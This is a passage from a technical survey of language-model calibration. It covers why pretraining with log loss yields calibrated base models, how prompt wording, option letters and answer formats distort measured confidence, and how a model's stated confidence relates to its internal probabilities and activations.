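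Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, and then scale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. If p(A) is the real share and p̂(A) the model's, the average log loss changes by

L(s) − L(1) = −p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A)).

At s = 1, the slope of this function is p̂(A) − p(A), so its size is δ. Here the slope is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. The best value is about 0.64, which brings the model's share down to 0.6 and cuts the loss by 0.023. Whenever δ is not zero, a simple rescaling like this would lower the loss. If the model is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling, ordinary training should push δ toward zero.

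This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold, whereas ECE covers all levels of confidence. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues need only this weak form for their main result, that calibrated base models must make some errors. The argument also holds only for data on which the loss is near its minimum. When an image classifier overfits, its loss on new images rises above that minimum, which is why training with the same loss can leave it overconfident.

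Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested directly whether such improvements remain. They measured next-token predictions on 96 web texts from August 2026, chosen to limit overlap with the training data. ECE was between 0.004 and 0.016 for 23 base models from the Pythia and Qwen families, with 14 million to 72 billion parameters. They then fitted corrections that used only a model's probabilities, and tested them on held-out texts. Across 45 models, a two-parameter correction of the most likely token's probability never lowered the log loss by more than 0.05%. More flexible corrections of the whole distribution lowered it by less than 0.34%. Almost no easy improvement therefore remained, but a more sophisticated correction might gain more, so these figures are a lower limit on the remaining miscalibration.

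### From tokens to answers

A model with good next-token probabilities may still have miscalibrated confidence in an answer that it can word in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to this case. They group sampled replies by meaning, as described earlier, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every wording of its most common answer whenever its confidence is 70%.

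The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the factor s can now differ for each level of confidence. At confidence c and accuracy a, the slope of the loss with respect to ln s is c − a. If c and a differ at any level, some adjustment lowers the loss. If they are equal at every level, no adjustment does, because the loss is convex in ln s and a slope of zero marks its minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any rule for grouping replies, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated models are those whose loss such adjustments can barely lower.

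Nakkiran and colleagues next assume that pretraining removes any improvement that the model could easily learn. Existing proofs support this only in part. The assumption is fairly modest, since the model need not be the best possible one, but it raises the question of which adjustments are easy for a model that writes one token at a time.

To make an answer less likely, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token. Suppose it multiplies the favored answer's probability by s, and let g be the probability that a reply will give that answer if it continues with a certain token. The model then multiplies that token's probability by 1 − g + sg, before rescaling. For example, if the favored answer is Canberra and s = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 for opening with "Canberra" and 1 for opening with "Sydney". If replies that open with "The" go on to name each city half the time, the factor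 for "The" is 0.75. The model can compute these factors only if it can estimate which answer a reply will give before the reply names a city. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjustment from those estimates.

Their theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can estimate the distribution of its answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct one. The theory covers only training with log loss or a similar proper scoring rule, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model writes out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning), because the model usually can't predict its final answer beforehand.

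### Testing the three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for math only, chain-of-thought reasoning. They sampled 50 replies to each question, for up to 10,000 questions per set. For factual questions, a second language model merged equivalent answers such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA".

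| Model and reply style | Calibration predicted? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | No | Underconfident in math |
| Instruct, phrase or sentence | No | Often overconfident |
| Instruct, chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Developers make "instruct" models by training pretrained models further to act as assistants, usually in several stages. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of these stages by comparing three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better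 calibrated. This agrees with the theory, since instruction tuning uses log loss and DPO does not. OpenAI had seen a similar decline in GPT-4's calibration after reinforcement learning. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, so it can't establish that instruction tuning is harmless to calibration in general.

The underconfidence of base models in chain-of-thought math can be explained by how confidence is measured, which is as the share of written solutions that reach the most common answer. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem end in 42 and the other 20 end in various wrong numbers. Confidence in 42 is 0.6, but on such problems the most common answer is almost always right, so accuracy is close to 1. The 0.6 would be a good estimate of how often a single solution is right, but it is too low for the most common answer. The same base models were calibrated on math when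 they had to answer immediately, so the subject itself was not the cause.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained these weights to produce the original model's final answers to GSM8K problems straight from the question. The goal was to match the original model's mix of answers, whether or not they were correct. The original model was well calibrated where the match was close. Both the match and calibration were poor for chain of thought, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. These results support the mechanism but don't prove it, since they cover only 15 combinations of model and reply style, all on one set of problems.

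### Does size matter?

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend among base models that answered directly, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were very well calibrated. They compared calibration with accuracy rather than with size alone, because developers often don't publish how much data and computing power they used to train a model. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

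Both results can be right because they concern different signals. Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to an option's letter, so the model also had to work out which letter stood for which option. Small models may be worse at this, and the same difficulty would explain why worked examples also improved calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often a model's free-form answers agreed with each other, and they always supplied worked examples, which may have removed much of the difficulty. Neither group tested this explanation.

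Increasing model size slightly improves calibration on ordinary next-token prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ECE was 0.008 lower for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.009. ECE showed no clear change between 14 and 72 billion parameters. The smallest model was already so well calibrated that larger models had little room to improve on it.

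Larger models make better predictions, but calibration doesn't measure that improvement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a model would be fully calibrated even if it ignored the preceding text and always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

### Where the argument stops

Strictly, the theory applies only when the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Models aren't pretrained on trivia alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training text is broad enough for a model to answer trivia questions as if it had been trained only on them. They extend the argument to several subjects at once. A model might be overconfident in algebra and underconfident in trivia, so that the errors cancel overall. If it can distinguish the two kinds of question, adjusting its confidence separately for each would lower its loss, so training should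 remove both errors.

Questions about common misconceptions are a likely exception, because a model that matches human text also reproduces popular errors. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their theory to allow miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which consists of such questions. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on it when the prompt included lettered answer options, so miscalibration may depend on the question format. They also caution that their tests can't separate the truth from what people say.

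The theory also does not guarantee full calibration, in which the probabilities of all the possible answers are right at the same time. A model could not learn all the necessary adjustments from a realistic amount of data, because there are too many combinations of probabilities.

Long texts pose a different problem, because a model is trained to continue human text but has to continue its own when it writes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' log loss on human text with their entropy, which is their average log loss on text they generate. In a model calibrated in this sense, the two are equal. In passages of up to 1,024 tokens, entropy rose further and further above log loss as small errors accumulated. Larger models did hardly better than small ones on encyclopedia articles and stories. At the rate of improvement that Cao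 and colleagues consider typical of text, cutting the error to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much data.

In principle, a single adjustment to the probabilities of whole texts could remove this mismatch without raising the log loss, but computing it would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Cao and colleagues prove that a token-by-token correction is also possible if one can predict the entropy of the remaining text, but their procedure is too slow to be practical. As with chain of thought, the correction depends on the model's future output, which is hard to predict.

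## How much do prompt and answer format change measured confidence?

The base models in the last section did well with carefully chosen prompts, usually ones with worked examples. Token confidence is the probability of a specific string after a specific text, so changing the prompt or answer format can change it even if the model's knowledge stays the same. Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers is one example.

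A single space can change a model's measured calibration. Multiple-choice prompts often end with "Answer:", and the researcher then compares the probabilities of the option letters. In Llama 3.1, "D" and "D" with a space in front are different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared them on 15 models using MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Treating the space and the letter as one token cut the ECE of a small Gemma 3 base model from 0.074 to 0.017, while accuracy rose only from 56% to 58%. It also changed which model had the highest accuracy. But the instruction-tuned version of the same Gemma model had an ECE of about 0.20 either way, so formatting doesn't explain all miscalibration.

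### Dividing out a preference for certain labels

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was very sensitive to the worked examples in its prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had it classify film reviews as positive or negative. Swapping the order of two examples lowered one version's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, close to chance. They found that GPT-3 favored labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in pretraining text. On a test with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

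Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures this preference with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". After one prompt with a negative and a positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. If e_k is the probability of label k for the empty input and p_k its probability for a real one, the corrected probability is

q_k = (p_k / e_k) / Σ_j (p_j / e_j).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" when the input is empty, and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by the empty input's gives 0.86 and 1.33, which become about 0.39 and 0.61 when rescaled to sum to 1. The answer changes from positive to negative because the model gave "positive" a lower probability with the review than without it.

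The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at classifying news topics from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no examples. The size of the gain depends on the text used as the empty input. In one film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man."

Contextual calibration assumes that a model should give all labels equal probability when the input contains no information. It does not compare confidence with accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish it from calibration in the statistical sense. If 70% of the reviews were positive, 0.7 would be the right probability for an empty input. The original 0.6 might then be well calibrated, and the corrected 0.39 would be too low.

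### When wordings compete

Different wordings of one answer split its probability, as in the earlier Canberra example. If a researcher ranks options by the probability of their text, the split can change which answer the model appears to choose. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. If a model gives 0.5 to "bathtub", which isn't an option, 0.02 to "puddle" and 0.01 to "whirlpool bath", the ranking selects "puddle", although most of the probability is on baths.

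The probability a model assigns to an answer can vary greatly with its wording. When the prompt asked why a bar had closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first answer was about 55 times as probable as the second, though both are equally sensible.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the question raises the probability of an option:

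score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral text)

The neutral text is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0001 after that phrase and "puddle" has 0.001, their scores are 100 and 20, so "whirlpool bath" becomes the answer. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. On an easier set, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%, possibly because the right answers were often stock phrases, which the correction penalizes.

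A PMI score can rank options, but a score of 100 is not a probability, so it can't be checked for calibration. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) add that PMI lowers the scores of answers that fit many questions. They also show that competition between wordings can't change the choice if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35 and all other strings share 0.10. Even if the whole 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55. The choice is therefore safe, but the true confidence in "whirlpool bath" could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, depending on how much of the 0.10 belongs to its synonyms.

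For instruction-tuned models, listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples nearly solved the problem, and competition could then have changed the model's choice on at most 5% of questions. PMI generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options, so there is little reason to use it on current chat models in multiple-choice tests.

### Option letters and their order

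Lettered options avoid this competition, but models may favor certain letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose option A whether it was heat, electrical, solar or light. In the three orders where A was wrong, its probability was 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68, and nearly all the rest was on heat. A researcher who used only one of these orders would record a fairly confident mistake. Averaging over the three gives heat the highest probability, at 0.40.

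Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 sets of questions, rotating the options so that each one appeared once under every letter. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions where the model's chosen option changes with the order, and the skew, which is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the letters. When a model picks the same option in every order, its answers fall equally on every letter, so the standard deviation of the letters' shares over all answers is exactly the flip rate times the skew.

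Suppose 40% of a model's answers flip, and 55% of the answers to those questions are A, with 15% for each other letter. The skew is 0.173, so the overall spread is 0.4 × 0.173 = 0.069. A model that flips on only 16% of questions but always answers A on them has a skew of 0.433 and the same overall spread, so a single bias score can't distinguish the two models.

On questions with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 percentage points on average depending on which letter was correct. The table compares two corrections. The first divides out the model's average preference for each letter, much like contextual calibration. The second repeats each question with the options in reverse order and multiplies each option's two probabilities.

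| Correction | Accuracy range across letters (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions always answered wrong the same way (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | – |
| Divide by letter preference | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Multiply with reversed order | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

Dividing by the letter preference mainly reduced the skew and left the flip rate almost unchanged. Multiplying by the probabilities from the reversed order removed about a third of the flips, but many of the answers that became stable were wrong, so a stable answer is only weak evidence that the model knows it.

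The three newest models in the study, all from OpenAI, answered 535 MMLU questions with a single letter. Because their answers vary from one call to the next, Ok and colleagues also repeated each question with the options in the same order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of repeats and 1.6% of reorderings, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 6.2% and 6.7%. Reordering had a clear extra effect only on GPT-6 Luna, which changed its answer on 16.8% of repeats and 21.0% of reorderings. None of the three had a detectable preference for certain letters, though the test was conservative. Letter bias may therefore be much weaker in these models than in the open ones, but results from three models on one set of questions aren't enough to establish that.

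Option length also affects which answer models choose. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) found that lengthening the correct option raised accuracy for every model tested, including GPT-4o, and lengthening a wrong option lowered it.

### None of the above

The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested chose "none of the above" too rarely, and much stronger models had the same problem. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct answers to MMLU questions with "None of the above" and tested 28 models, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Accuracy changed little when the phrase replaced a wrong option instead.

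GPT-4o-mini's probability for its chosen letter fell by only about 0.03 on average despite the loss of accuracy, so a model that was calibrated before the format change would have become strongly overconfident. Some of the accuracy loss may come from questions that didn't suit the change. GPT-4o selected the questions, and its judgments of suitability agreed with people's on only 72.4% of a sample of 200, so one of the remaining options may sometimes have been a defensible answer.

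Tam and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on such questions with direct preference optimization. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when another option was right. So the training seems to have worked partly by making the model choose "None of the above" more often, not only by making it better at rejecting wrong options.

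### The first token of a chat model's reply

Reading the probabilities of the option letters assumes that the reply starts with one of those letters. A chat model may instead start with "Sure" or refuse to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most likely option letter at the first token with the answer that six chat models then wrote. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral and 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model. That Llama model's written answers were right on 41.0% of questions, compared with 34.9% for its first-token answers. On opinion questions, which it often refused to answer, disagreement reached 66.2%.

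Stricter instructions usually reduced the disagreement between first-token and written answers without removing it. A formatting example that ended in "Answer: C" increased the disagreement for most models. With this example, C was the largest Llama 2 model's most likely first-token option about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start with a letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers to changes in the prompt, except in a model whose two answers usually matched.

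A high first-token probability can also reflect how predictably a model begins its reply rather than how likely its answer is to be right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Gemma 4 31B to start its solutions to grade-school math problems with different tokens. The chat version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, but its accuracy was nearly the same with the alternatives. The base model's accuracy fell from 70.0% with its most likely first token to 55.3% with the twentieth most likely.

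### Stated confidence under different prompts

Most studies of prompt sensitivity measure accuracy, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes, so there is less evidence on stated confidence. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, using two equivalent wordings, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), rewording the request for confidence changed the stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer did. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases.

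Confidence scores from two prompt wordings can be highly correlated but differently calibrated. If one wording raised every score by 0.1, the correlation would be perfect, but ECE could change by as much as 0.1. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tested whether models can judge direct causes, found that no style of prompt gave the best calibration across models and datasets. Asking a small Gemma 4 model to reason step by step moved its stated confidence closer to its average accuracy, which lowered ECE on three datasets. It didn't consistently improve AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from mistakes.

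### Uncertainty or artefact?

Whether a model's answer flips when the options are reordered gives information about its uncertainty. Ok and colleagues found that flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities distinguished questions with flips from those without, with a median AUROC of 0.85. Among questions that a model got wrong in every order, the AUROC was still 0.76, so the gap wasn't just a proxy for accuracy. But they did not show that uncertainty causes the flips.

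The direction of the flips is mostly an artefact of letter preference. It matched the preference that Ok and colleagues had measured on separate questions. Dividing by that preference reduced the skew, while dividing by the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters increased it. The effects of spaces, competing wordings and conversational openings are also artefacts, because they depend on which string the researcher scores. A researcher can reduce these artefacts by rotating the options, grouping equivalent wordings and scoring the answer the model actually writes.

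The choice of token alone can't explain overconfidence on "none of the above" questions, because a model that picks a wrong option with almost its usual confidence would mislead a user who saw the same question.

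## Does stated confidence match a model's internal probabilities?

A model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities only loosely. In one open model, several measures of an answer's token probability together explained about 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether stated confidence or internal probability better predicts accuracy, partly because they measured the two in different ways.

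### Two early studies

Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled agreement. They also tested four other chat models. On TriviaQA, asking for one guess and its probability gave at most half the ECE of sampled agreement for three of the five models. On science exam questions, most of the gain came from asking for four guesses with a probability for each, and using the one the model rated most probable.

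| ECE on science questions (SciQ) | Sampled agreement | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several possible answers from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. A model that has to list both Canberra and Sydney as possible capitals of Australia may leave some probability for Sydney.

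*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported much less favorable results for stated confidence. It tested five models on eight sets of questions, including arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, which may imitate how people talk about confidence. GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.377 and an average AUROC of 0.551. GPT-4 did better, with averages of 0.180 and 0.627, but its confidence still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school math with written reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was only 0.064 because that constant confidence was close to its overall accuracy, even though it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

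Xiong and colleagues then compared GPT-3.5's stated confidence with its agreement over five sampled solutions, on five of the question sets:

| Signal from GPT-3.5 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, after written reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Stated, with several guesses | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement of five reasoned samples | 0.187 | 0.730 |

The middle row uses Tian and colleagues' prompt, and its ECE is slightly better than sampled agreement's. So the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Stated confidence can roughly match accuracy if the prompt asks for alternatives, but agreement was better at identifying mistakes, especially in math, where its AUROC was 0.927. Tian and colleagues' own results fit this reading. They measured how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are discarded, and ChatGPT's single stated number scored about the same as agreement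 on trivia and science questions.

The two signals can also complement each other. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 five times for several ranked guesses and fitted the probabilities that best explained the rankings. This gave an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for agreement alone.

### The same answers scored in three contexts

Kim and Kang's experiment with fixed answers shows a further problem with comparing stated confidence to token confidence. They gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues' study, that asks for a guess and the probability that it is correct. They then compared each answer's stated confidence with its token confidence when the same answer followed different texts. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had between 734 and 1,155 answers.

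| Signal | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the question and "Answer:" | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

A researcher would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers much better than token confidence if they read token confidence after the bare question, and the opposite if they read it after the original prompt. Token confidence had a higher AUROC after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. Since AUROC depends only on order, the original prompt must have changed how token confidence ranked the answers, not just raised all the values.

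The average ECE hardly moved because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Token confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the lower average is off by about 0.15 and the higher by 0.43, while for a model that is right 70% of the time, they are off by 0.55 and 0.03. The original prompt gave better-calibrated token confidence in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below. Changing the prompt also changed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations, each time by more than chance would explain.

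Kim and Kang also added the parts of the prompt one at a time. Most of the change in AUROC came from an instruction to reply with only a short guess, and much less came from adding the request for a probability. A likely reason is that a chat model without the instruction tends to answer in a full sentence, so the probability of the one-word answer "Canberra" partly measures how terse the model is. The effect on AUROC was also small when the models answered with option letters, which leave less room for differences in style.

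This experiment doesn't settle the dispute between the two early studies, since both estimated the model's probabilities from repeated samples. But agreement also depends on the prompt used for sampling, and Tian and colleagues sampled direct answers while Xiong and colleagues sampled worked solutions.

Stated confidence can also be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. When Kim and Kang replaced the model's guess with an answer of their choosing, the correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than a wrong answer from another model. In 46% of pairs the two received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. The models also tended to favor their own wrong answers. Changing a correct answer from one accepted spelling to another moved stated confidence by 0.114, about twice the average gap between correct and wrong answers.

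### How a model produces the number

A model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. In their prompts, the answer came first, then a line break, then the request for a confidence rating. A token's activations cannot depend on later tokens, so any estimate present at the line break must have formed before the request.

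Kumaran and colleagues computed the difference between the model's typical activations for high and low confidence ratings. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The same change one token later had no effect. They also copied the line break's activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell even though the question and answer stayed the same, so the activations at the line break carry information about confidence, not only about the content of the answer.

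Kumaran and colleagues also blocked information from reaching the position where the model writes its rating. Blocking information from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking information from the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve an earlier estimate instead of reassessing the answer. The 21% figure comes from a very short prompt. With a longer prompt, the same block had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the words in between. The researchers regard retrieval as the main route but probably not the only one. They found similar evidence in a small Qwen model and in Magistral Small, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

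The retrieved estimate differs from token confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even if they are right, the stated rating was no more useful than the answer's average log probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

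### Separate directions for confidence and correctness

Smaller models' stated confidence can be nearly useless even when their activations contain much better information about whether an answer is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions, and 97.7% of its stated confidence values were at the top of the scale. These values barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701, and the best linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict whether an answer is right, reached 0.837.

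Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in the model's activations. They fitted two linear probes to the base model Qwen2.5-7B. One predicted how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and its output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. The other predicted the confidence the model stated. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

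That conclusion is plausible but slightly stronger than the geometric evidence supports. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles, and two probes can make correlated predictions even when their weights are perpendicular. Miao and Ungar addressed this by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity, and found that the sets were about as far apart as random ones. When they instead defined each direction as the difference between average activations for high and low values, the cosine similarity rose to 0.26 in one layer. They also asked for the model's confidence without having it solve the problem, whereas Kumaran and colleagues asked about an answer the model had already given. Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 in that setting means its stated confidence carried some information about correctness.

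Miao and Ungar next used the confidence direction to change what the models stated. They collected activations under 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, then subtracted the average for low stated values from the average for high ones, question by question. The result is a steering vector v. While the model generates its rating, the method replaces the activations h in one layer with

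h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and v is scaled to the typical size of the activations. With a vector taken from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an α of −0.5 lowered the chat version's average stated confidence from 87.8% to 39.2%.

A single value of α can't fix calibration, because it would move every rating in the same direction. Miao and Ungar therefore chose α separately for each question. The accuracy probe predicted how likely the model was to solve the problem, and a curve fitted on other questions gave the α that would on average produce that rating. On competition math, ECE fell as follows:

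| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These figures compare the average of 50 stated ratings with the share of 50 attempts that were right, so a single rating would be less reliable. The steered rating is essentially the probe's estimate, which Miao and Ungar had fitted and adjusted on questions with known answers. Anyone with access to the activations could report that estimate directly. Still, the experiment shows that these models contain a usable estimate before they start to answer, and that developers can bring stated confidence closer to it without retraining.

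### Hedging words

People rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage. They are more likely to notice whether it writes "Canberra" or "probably Canberra". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, checked whether such hedges follow sampled agreement. For an answer with one claim, their score is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

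Google's Gemini Ultra estimates decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict the claim. If the claim is that Australia's capital is Canberra and 6 of the 20 samples name another city, confidence is 0.7. The score is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, so a flat "Canberra" with a decisiveness of 1 scores 0.7, while a hedged answer with a decisiveness of 0.75 scores 0.95. The score doesn't depend on whether Canberra is right, so it measures agreement between the model's words and its samples, not calibration.

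Yona and colleagues compared models using a score that gives equal weight to every level of confidence from 0 to 1, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. Two GPT and three Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 under an ordinary prompt because they never hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain helped only a little. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about people and things that were often obscure.

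Even 0.70 is unimpressive, because a model that hedged every answer equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt and found only a weak correlation. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and often did not hedge answers they gave inconsistently. *MetaFaith* (2025), a later and broader study of the same question, adds a rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which equal hedging cannot improve.

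These results are compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that phrases such as "Almost certain" can be fairly well calibrated. Tian and colleagues' prompt made the model choose a phrase from a list for every answer, while Yona and colleagues let the model decide whether and how to hedge.

### Does reasoning first help?

Tian and colleagues concluded that written reasoning did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA was 0.110 with reasoning and 0.068 with a plain request. But the reasoning prompt asked for confidence in a second message, and the ECE was 0.131 with the same two-message format but no reasoning. In that fairer comparison, calibration was slightly better with reasoning on all three question sets.

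Models trained to produce long reasoning show a clearer benefit. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models built on the same base. The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC alike in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for instance, a Qwen2.5 model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.042, while the ordinary chat version had 0.129. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 73% and 72%, so accuracy can't explain the difference. (Two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main results, so one set may be a copying error.)

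The reasoning itself seems to matter more than the training. Yoon and colleagues gave an ordinary GLM-4 model three examples of long reasoning to imitate. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Two other chat models improved less.

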